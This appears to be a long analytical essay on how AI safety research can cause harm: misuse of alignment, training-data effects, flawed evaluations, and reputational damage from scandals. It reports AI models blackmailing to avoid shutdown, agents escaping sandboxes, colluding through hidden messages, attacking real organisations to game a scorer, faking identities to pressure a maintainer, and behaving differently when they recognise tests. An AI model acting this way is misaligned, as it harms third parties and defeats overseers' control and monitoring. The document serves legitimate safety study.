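The drug designers' software became dangerous only after they changed its purpose, but an alignment method might enable harm without any change, because it makes an AI system do what someone wants, whoever that is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, apply this to future AI that is far better than people at every kind of intellectual work. Such a system might take power from humanity to pursue its own goals if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned, whoever controls it might use it to take power. Progress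 on alignment can therefore make dictatorship easier, because a would-be dictator can't depend on an AI that ignores orders.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat this as a trade-off that depends on the circumstances. They think that some possible alignment methods wouldn't make misuse more likely, but that many current ones plausibly do. For example, if a method lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 6% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 5%, the total risk falls only from 13% to 11%, because the added misuse risk cancels half the benefit.

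The first number depends on whether misaligned AI would seek power at all. One objection is that an AI would usually do better to pursue its goal directly than to gather extreme power first. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a capable system could do both, and that more power always helps with a goal that has no natural limit, such as maximising pleasure. If the objection is right, alignment has less takeover risk to remove, so the harm from misuse could outweigh the benefit. They recommend work on robustness, AI control and especially good governance.

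Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that people are already misusing alignment methods. The methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. China's rules require AI output to reflect "core socialist values", and its internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer, about half concerning political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can also make a model reflect their views. Grok's tone shifted soon after Elon Musk promised to correct answers he disagreed with, apparently because xAI had changed Grok's standing instructions.

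These cases show that governments and companies use alignment methods for political ends, but not how much safety researchers contributed. Companies needed most of the same methods to make chatbots that customers would pay for. As Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, governments can also censor AI without these methods by banning foreign models. But a ban deprives the country of a useful product, while alignment methods let a government keep the product and remove the answers it dislikes. Better methods should make this censorship harder to notice or get around.

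Ball and Hackemann still don't want alignment research to stop. They cite reported suicides that they attribute to missing or faulty safeguards, and warn that criminals and terrorists could use unprotected models much more easily. They also expect misalignment to do more damage as AI systems act with less supervision. They want outside auditors to check the values companies train into their models, better tests for censorship, and enough competition that users can choose another model. They also consider the libertarian view that ways around a model's safeguards are a kind of insurance for freedom, much as private networks let people avoid internet censorship. On that view, a paper that helps to block these workarounds could do harm in one country and good in another.

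### Safety writing as training data

Censorship can also affect AI systems whose makers never intended it. Ball and Hackemann report that Western models give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese because the Chinese state has influenced so much of the available text. Some researchers worry that writing about dangerous AI could affect models in a similar way.

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, suggested that training a model on predictions that powerful AI will have bad goals may make it more likely to adopt such goals. Turner also worried that training data could make models better at getting around security and monitoring. One possible mechanism, according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, is role-play. If a situation resembles a story or paper about a scheming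 AI, the model may continue the pattern it has learned.

The essay *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* goes further and calls the published literature an "adversarial training manual" for future systems. Its main evidence is an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was being tested. This is a good reason to worry about models that recognise tests, but it isn't evidence that they learned to do so from safety papers. The essay includes no experiment comparing models trained with and without such papers.

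*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports a more direct experiment. The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from data with most writing about AI filtered out. For the other two, they added artificial papers, news articles and stories in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The added text made up about 1% of the training data.

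They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Training text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
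|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra text about misaligned AI had a small effect, and only in the scenarios it covered. The text contained about 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), equivalent to 550,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each. If every paper contributed equally to the six-point rise, each would add about 0.00001 percentage points.

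Removing text made more difference, but the filter took out over 9% of the main training data, including science fiction about evil robots. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the change came from removing safety research. Tice and colleagues also didn't have the resources to train each model several times, so they don't know how much the results would vary by chance.

Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to follow instructions and behave safely. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one with extra aligned text 9%. Surprisingly, the model with extra misaligned text now did better than the ordinary model. One possible explanation is that a model needs to have learned about bad behaviour before later training can target it effectively. But in other versions, where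 they added the misaligned text only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

The most effective documents often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. An author worried about training data therefore doesn't have to avoid writing about misalignment, and may even help by describing how an AI should respond.

### Does the effect survive in real products?

Anthropic has looked for the effect in its own models. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. When Claude had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on what it had learned to expect of an AI from earlier training text. Training on documents about the character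 Anthropic wants Claude to have and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic then announced that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* objects that the research hardly supports this. ("Hyperstition" is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to create it.) The objection is strong because good stories can correct behaviour that a model learned elsewhere. Claude could have learned blackmail from the many stories about people blackmailing each other. However, the experiment does show that documents of this kind can still influence a model after later training.

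AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters much more. The group has a stake in the answer because critics have told it not to publish AI takeover scenarios. Its main evidence is a 2025 Anthropic experiment that trained models on fake documents about Claude. A model trained on documents saying Claude often cheats on tasks cheated more than one trained on documents saying it never does, but fairly simple further training removed most of the tendency.

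Another critic illustrates the difference in scale with a hypothetical model that could have either a good or a bad character. Extra writing about misalignment might multiply the odds of the bad character by four (two bits). If later training then divides those odds by about a million (20 bits), the writing hardly matters.

An experiment on a different question supports this view. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a large set of documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter of fair rules, then showed it 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter about as readily in conversation. Baines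 and colleagues didn't test text about misaligned AI, but if a few examples can undo the effect of so many documents, they could presumably undo harmful effects as well as good ones.

The reassurance is weakest in situations that later training doesn't cover, and Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from such situations. AI Futures Project argues that even there, companies should filter their training data rather than ask everyone to stop discussing the danger. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering may be necessary for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Filtering would leave the papers available to people, but it depends on every company being willing to do it.

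### The case for openness

Outsiders can check a company's claims only if they know what it did. Baines and colleagues tested their own version of a method that Anthropic had described publicly, and found it had less effect when their documents described the desired behaviour without demonstrating it. They warned that their version might differ from what leading companies do, and said more openness would settle whether it does. Tice and colleagues released their models, data and tests so that others could look for mistakes. They acknowledged that someone could use the same approach to make a model worse, but considered the effect modest and said there were simpler ways to do it.

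*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) makes a related argument about a training method that can strengthen a model's existing bad behaviour. An attacker could use the method deliberately, but the leading companies have probably already seen the effect in their own tests, so secrecy would mainly prevent independent researchers from checking for it. In terms of the formula, publication helps defenders a lot and may save a well-resourced attacker little time.

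This argument is less convincing when few people know about an attack and nobody can fix the flaw it exploits. Withholding the details can reduce the danger, but it also makes the result harder to check. When the drug-discovery scientists tried this, their journal's reviewers could examine the missing details, but other scientists had to take the result on trust.

Openness also depends on authors discussing the risks honestly. Many leading AI conferences now require a statement about a paper's effects on society. A review of such statements from a 2020 conference, cited by Ball and Hackemann, found that most were superficial and emphasised benefits. The 2026 guidelines for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, even supply a sentence for authors to use when they think the implications are well established.

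### Who published the disputed findings

Established organisations published most of the prominent examples. Anthropic produced the blackmail test, the experiment with fake documents and the disputed explanation of Claude's behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, had worked at OpenAI before the group published its scenarios. The drug-discovery scientists were experienced researchers who were new to weapons risks, and they didn't work in AI safety. A few well-known cases can't show how often beginners publish something dangerous, because a beginner's paper is less likely to attract attention even if an attacker finds it useful.

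Some research is also too expensive for most newcomers. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip. But anyone can look for weaknesses in a public chatbot and post the results the same day. Extra recruits are therefore more likely to find new attacks than to change what models learn about AI. Whether those attacks do net harm depends largely on whether the recruits report them to someone who can fix the weakness before criminals use it.

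## False assurance and direct harm from safety evaluations

Safety evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. AI companies and governments use them to decide whether to release a model and with what precautions. An undiscovered weakness is dangerous, particularly when a flawed evaluation has led people to believe it isn't there. Evaluations can also do harm directly, because testing for dangerous abilities means letting a model use them. In 2026, models under test broke into the systems of outside organisations.

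### From a flawed test to harm

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "false sense of security problem", in which work meant to make AI safer leads people to skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. A safety test can cause this problem if it measures the wrong thing or misses many dangerous systems. The harm occurs when a decision-maker releases a system or drops a precaution because of the result, and if nobody relies on the test, it only wastes effort.

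Suppose that 20 out of every 100 new systems are dangerous and that a test passes every safe one. If the test misses 10% of the dangerous systems, two of them pass along with the 80 safe ones, so a system that passes has a 2 in 82 chance of being dangerous, or 2.4%. If the test misses 60%, 12 dangerous systems pass, and the chance is 12 in 92, or 13%. In general,

risk after a pass = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

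where p is the risk before the test and m is the share of dangerous systems that the test misses.

A pass on the better test lowers the estimated risk by almost nine tenths, and a pass on the weaker one lowers it by about a third. Both results are useful to someone who knows which test was used. But if a company believes its test misses 10% of dangerous systems when it misses 60%, the systems it releases will be more than five times as likely to be dangerous as it thinks.

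Whether the weaker test does harm overall depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have considered a 20% risk too high and released nothing, using the test leads to the release of 12 dangerous systems. If it would have released all 100 anyway, the test prevents the release of eight dangerous ones. Commercial pressure probably makes the second case common, which is the best defence of imperfect tests.

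Even an accurate test can lead to a harmful release. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society, because other people bear much of the risk. If the developer would accept a 5% risk and the public only 1%, an accurate test that finds a risk between the two leads to a release the public wouldn't want. Wei Dai's argument about visible problems raises a similar worry. Guest and colleagues recommend using outside auditors and keeping the ability to restrict or withdraw a system after release, and they are confident that such measures can keep alignment work very beneficial overall.

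### Benchmarks that track general capability

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything other than general ability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model, watch its safety score rise and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They tested for it as follows:

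1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.
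3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and zero means no relationship.

Developers treated two benchmarks of how well models satisfy human preferences as measures of alignment, but both correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, so ranking models by MT-Bench was nearly the same as ranking them by ability. It was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Both benchmarks correlated almost exactly as strongly with the amount of computing power used in training. For comparison, benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%.

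The correlation between safety benchmark scores and general capabilities is less surprising given that people prefer capable assistants, a point Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the paper, made about RLHF in 2022. A high correlation undermines the claim that safety research produced the improvement, but it doesn't make a benchmark worthless, because more capable models may really cause fewer accidents. A low correlation proves even less, since a benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero.

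Developers now also test how models behave over long tasks with software tools. These tests are closer to the situations people worry about, but models can also do damage with the tools.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. In all three cases, the testers had switched off safeguards used in the public versions to measure everything the models could do.

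The largest case involved OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were doing hacking exercises in sandboxes (isolated computers) that could reach an internal service for installing software. The agents exploited flaws in that service to get onto the internet and leave messages for each other. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data.

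METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and a Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had found a way to cheat within four hours, but wrongly expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they expected, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

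The test itself was part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no known solution. The 198 tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

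People at OpenAI had seen warning signs too. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, agents overloaded the software service and it failed. The security team repaired it and OpenAI restarted the tests, but the leaders handling the problem didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Within days, the agents had found new ways to leave messages and reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals, which suggest that the repair gave false assurance. The security team closed the routes it knew about and took that as a reason to continue.

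OpenAI has since begun isolating its sandboxes more strictly and now requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. It is also training models to stop when a task turns out to be impossible. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

### Breaches in Anthropic's and AISI's tests

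OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the tests. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test computers had internet access, but the instructions told the model they didn't. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the answer.

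In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. By the end of July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of these incidents went undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

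AISI's case differs because its testers had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

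Some of AISI's instructions had mistakenly led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But that doesn't fully explain its behaviour, because it also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced", even though its years without an incident were evidence only about weaker models.

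AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is introducing live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out similar rules for its outside testers, who must confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed and tell the model what it may and may not do. If someone has left a connection open, it is false to tell the model that it has none, but an instruction such as "don't use the internet" still applies.

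### What earlier tests had missed

A test is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. Anthropic had audited its models' behaviour before release but found no sign of anything this severe. In a September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area. It has since built three simulated tests based on the summer's events. The table shows how often five of its models misbehaved in each.

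| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Attempt to escape the sandbox | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who ran only the Hugging Face test would have passed every model, including Mythos 5, which was behind most of AISI's incidents. The test does detect some dangerous models, since a version of another model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Mythos 5.1 would have seemed safe based on the escape test alone, although the model did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises.

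Unlike the preference benchmark scores, these results don't simply follow capability. Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of the five models but behaved much better than Mythos 5. The percentages still aren't reliable estimates of behaviour in ordinary use. An AI auditor runs each scenario and tries to provoke bad behaviour, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower. Anthropic is cautious even about ranking its models this way, and in research on automating alignment work it describes evaluations of this kind as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

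A safety test of ordinary size could also easily miss a rare but serious failure. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of including at least one case. The rate depended on how many exercises had a connection left open, so it doesn't measure the models' tendencies directly.

A safeguard can also perform well in testing and then not be switched on. Anthropic began releasing models with filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters didn't run on Anthropic's contractors' chats until April 2026. No test of the filters would have revealed this gap. Anthropic disclosed it in an August report that also raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic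 harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The usual fear is that a model will behave well only while it believes it is being watched. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it took the situation to be real. If a model with the same blackmail rates recognised 80% of its tests, testers would record blackmail in about 16% of runs, even though the model would blackmail in 55% of the situations it took to be real.

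The 2026 hacking simulations showed the opposite pattern. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, its written reasoning described the situation as at least partly fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the reasoning described the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it described the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

These results matter even though the model was right that nobody could get hurt, because Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as a simulation while attacking real systems. Recognising a test made Opus 4 look safer than it was, whereas Mythos 5 may have looked more dangerous for the same reason, so no single correction would work for both. Making tests more realistic could help with either problem, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a way to measure how easily someone can tell its audit transcripts from those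 of real use.

A model's written reasoning doesn't prove what it believed either. In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. Researchers had replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

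In July, Anthropic had also found it reassuring that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped on its own after it identified its target as real. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been luck.

The same reasoning could mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested an AI monitor, designed mainly to catch sabotage, on the record of Mythos 5's attack. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, though, since the monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

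### A precaution dropped before release

Anthropic's assessment also describes a decision based on mistaken assurance. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first on exercises meant to teach it to respect limits. Some of these set an impossible task and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure. The company trained the second version without these exercises and also penalised it for asking the user unnecessary questions.

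Anthropic had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazier, and little evidence that they helped. Employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it for release. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake, and says the removal probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour.

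A follow-up experiment supports this. Starting from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training, researchers trained another version with a broader set of these exercises. They scored how far each version twisted the evidence to justify its actions, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst. The new version averaged 2.8 and the released one 4.1. The new set was broader than the one Anthropic had removed, so the original exercises might have had a smaller effect.

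When Anthropic decided to leave the exercises out, it relied on alignment tests that didn't cover the situations in which Mythos 5 behaved worst. It also treated a difference too small to distinguish from chance as a sign that little had changed. If scores normally vary by five points between training runs, a real decline of four points looks like noise. Before dropping a precaution like this, a company needs a test precise enough to detect the smallest decline it would care about.

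The resulting damage is harder to assess. An older model, Opus 4.7, also attacked a real company, and Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test computers had been properly sealed. The decision is public only because Anthropic chose to describe it, so a lack of similar accounts from other companies is weak evidence that they haven't made such mistakes.

### Who ran the tests

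Established institutions ran all of these evaluations. A newcomer can publish a misleading benchmark, but it creates false assurance only if someone with authority relies on it. Newcomers also rarely get access to powerful models with the safeguards off. Broad recruitment would add to this kind of harm mainly by increasing the number of organisations with that access. If each tester has a 2% chance per year of failing to seal off a dangerous test, the chance that at least one fails is about 10% with five testers and 45% with 30. Shared rules like those Anthropic now imposes could offset much of that increase by making each tester more careful.

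A shortage of capable people may also have contributed. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training exercises faster than it could check them for flaws that reward cheating, which it suspects played a part in the incidents. It froze changes to the exercises for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of them. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. More people skilled at checking such work might have prevented some of the harm, but beginners might have dismissed the same warnings.

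Outside auditors are scarce too. Three people investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI, and their agreement excluded the questions of whether its safeguards worked and its planned fixes were adequate. But even preparing for an outside investigation can uncover problems. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR, which it had asked to investigate the first three.

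More auditors will achieve little if companies don't give them access to their systems. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers were getting the same kind of access to Anthropic's internal systems as its staff. This access also makes METR a more attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. An initial scan of METR's own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

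## How one person's conduct or errors can damage the field's reputation

After one researcher causes a scandal, outsiders may stop funding, citing or listening to anyone in the same field, even those whose own work is sound. This does harm only if the field deserved their trust. If the scandal exposes a real problem, they are right to trust the field less.

### Why outsiders judge a field by its worst-known member

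A legislator usually can't tell a good interpretability paper from a bad one, and has to go by things like who wrote it, who paid for it and whether those people seem honest. In AI safety, the authors and funders often come from the same few places. Coefficient Giving alone put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient. Researchers, funders and company staff are often friends, former colleagues or partners. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith, but the ties still look like conflicts of interest. The public also finds it hard to separate AI safety from effective altruism.

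Judging a small field by one scandal can be reasonable. Suppose an outsider sees a 90% chance that a field is sound, with 2% of its prominent people dishonest, and a 10% chance that it has a bad culture, with 20% dishonest. The outsider then learns that at least one prominent person is dishonest. If the field has 10 prominent people, the chance of a bad culture rises to 35%, because a sound field that small would probably have no dishonest prominent people. The chance rises to only 15% if there are 50 prominent people, and stays at about 10% if there are 500, because a field that large would almost certainly include someone dishonest even if it were sound.

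Treating the culprit as a randomly chosen member is a mistake that would raise the chance to 53%, whatever the field's size. People can easily make it because journalists report on the culprit and seldom on the other 499 members.

### What misconduct costs innocent scientists

Retractions let researchers measure how far the damage from a wrong or dishonest paper spreads. In *Retractions* (2014), Azoulay, Furman and colleagues examined 1,104 retracted biomedical papers. They used keywords to find about 60,000 papers on closely related topics and compared these with about 110,000 others from the same journals and periods. The retracted papers lost 69% of their citations, and the related papers, written by other people, lost 5.7%.

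The loss of citations depended on why the paper was retracted. Related papers lost none when the reason was plagiarism or a publisher's error, which don't invalidate the results. When the results were completely invalid, related papers lost 7.8% of their citations if the cause was deliberate deception and, on average, none if it was an honest mistake.

A typical affected field lost about 75 citations in total, equivalent to losing one paper from the top 7%. The loss was modest, but it grew every year with no sign of recovery. Fewer new papers appeared in these fields, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell even more sharply.

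Scientists may have left because they learned from the retraction that the topic was less promising, which would be sensible. Azoulay and colleagues think that they also left because they feared for their own reputations. University scientists cited the related papers less, but company scientists, who presumably care more about whether a finding leads to a product, cited them about as often as before. Readers might also reasonably suspect that a field with one known fraud has others.

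One team's fraud can reduce public funding for a field and lead other scientists to ignore useful work. In 2005 Woo-Suk Hwang's team in South Korea falsely claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. After the fraud was exposed, the South Korean government cut back its investment in stem cell research for five years. Other scientists avoided all of Hwang's work until 2007, when a Harvard team showed that some of his lesser claims were useful.

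Misconduct also harms the culprit's past co-authors. In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens studied 36 cases in which US investigators had confirmed misconduct. They tracked 856 scientists who had written papers with the culprits in the previous five years but had no part in the misconduct. Citations to these scientists' papers, excluding those written with the culprits, fell by 8–9% compared with a control group, though the true fall could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. The official definition of misconduct excludes honest error, so the study can't show whether honest mistakes would have the same effect.

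The least-cited quarter of collaborators lost 34% of their citations, while the most-cited quarter had no significant loss. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a similar pattern among co-authors of retracted papers, where the most eminent 10% were largely unaffected. A scandal in AI safety might therefore do little harm to famous researchers but a lot to recruits who have no track record yet.

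In Retraction Watch's *Work with someone who later commits misconduct?* (2017), Hussinger and Pellens call it wasteful that scientists stop using valid, publicly funded findings by past collaborators of someone who committed misconduct. They also warn that this discourages people from reporting a colleague, since those who report may share the blame.

Researchers of low standing can also cause this kind of harm. Azoulay and colleagues found that fields lost more citations when the culprit was the first author, who is often a student or junior researcher, than when it was the head of the laboratory. Hussinger and Pellens found that collaborators lost citations mainly when the culprit was in the less-cited half of offenders. A culprit's fame may protect collaborators by giving readers other reasons to trust them. These results suggest that recruiting more beginners raises the risk of reputational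 harm sooner than the risk of a mistaken research programme, which takes an influential leader.

These figures all measure how biomedical scientists cite each other. AI safety researchers also need the trust of lawmakers and company executives, who know less about the work and may react more strongly to a scandal or never hear about it.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

The best-known case close to AI safety involved a donor, Bankman-Fried. The FTX Future Fund, which he funded, began work in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. It had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), and said it had awarded $160 million by September.

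FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the Future Fund's whole team resigned that week. They wrote in a letter, quoted by Fortune (2022), that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The collapse also affected grantees outside AI. Fortune reported that ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, had told its staff that the last two payments of a grant from another Bankman-Fried family fund were on hold.

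Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged trust as well as funding. If he had been honest and his company had failed anyway, the same grants would have gone unpaid. The fraud also made people suspect that those who had praised him either knew about it or had poor judgement.

That suspicion was strongest inside the effective altruism movement. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, published in June 2023, compiles several surveys. In December 2022, more than 30% of the movement's members who responded said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. Average satisfaction with the movement fell by 0.5 to 1 point out of 10. A commenter with access to the data compared 951 people's answers before and after the collapse and found that 43% had become less satisfied and 4% more satisfied.

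Outsiders hardly noticed effective altruism's link to FTX, and most had barely heard of the movement, so they had little trust in it to lose. Among 233 US university students who had come across effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what it was and where they had heard of it. In surveys of the general public, about 99% of people who knew of the movement didn't mention FTX. The few who knew about both had a much lower opinion of the movement, although that estimate is very uncertain.

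Nobody had separately surveyed the outsiders who matter most to AI safety, such as machine learning researchers, technology workers and congressional staff, who were more likely to know about the connection. The same summary mentions claims that people in policy were unusually alarmed, but its authors suspected that supporters working in policy overestimate how much others care about the movement's troubles.

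The damage inside the movement lasted at least a year. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports that average satisfaction was 6.77 out of 10 around the end of 2023, below the 6.99 measured shortly after the collapse. The movement's own organisations also reported that its newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150, and that new pledges to give away part of one's income fell by about 70% in 2023. Some of this may reflect a lack of money for outreach, or other controversies that year.

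AI safety itself kept growing, and applications to MATS increased about 20-fold in the three years to late 2025. This is good evidence that the FTX scandal didn't cripple recruitment, but it doesn't rule out damage. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and the surge of interest in AI could have hidden a substantial loss.

Bankman-Fried was a central figure by 2022, but he had started as a recruit. William MacAskill met him when Bankman-Fried was a student and encouraged him to earn money to give away. A movement that speaks to more students is more likely to meet another person like him. But his fraud did so much damage because he had become one of the movement's largest donors and most visible supporters, and established leaders had welcomed both the money and the publicity.

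### OpenAI's money and the FrontierMath benchmark

A research group can lose trust over undisclosed funding even if its results are correct. In November 2024 Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original and very difficult mathematics problems. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

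A contractor for Epoch drew wide attention to the arrangement in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied on LessWrong that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch could check the results using a separate set of problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

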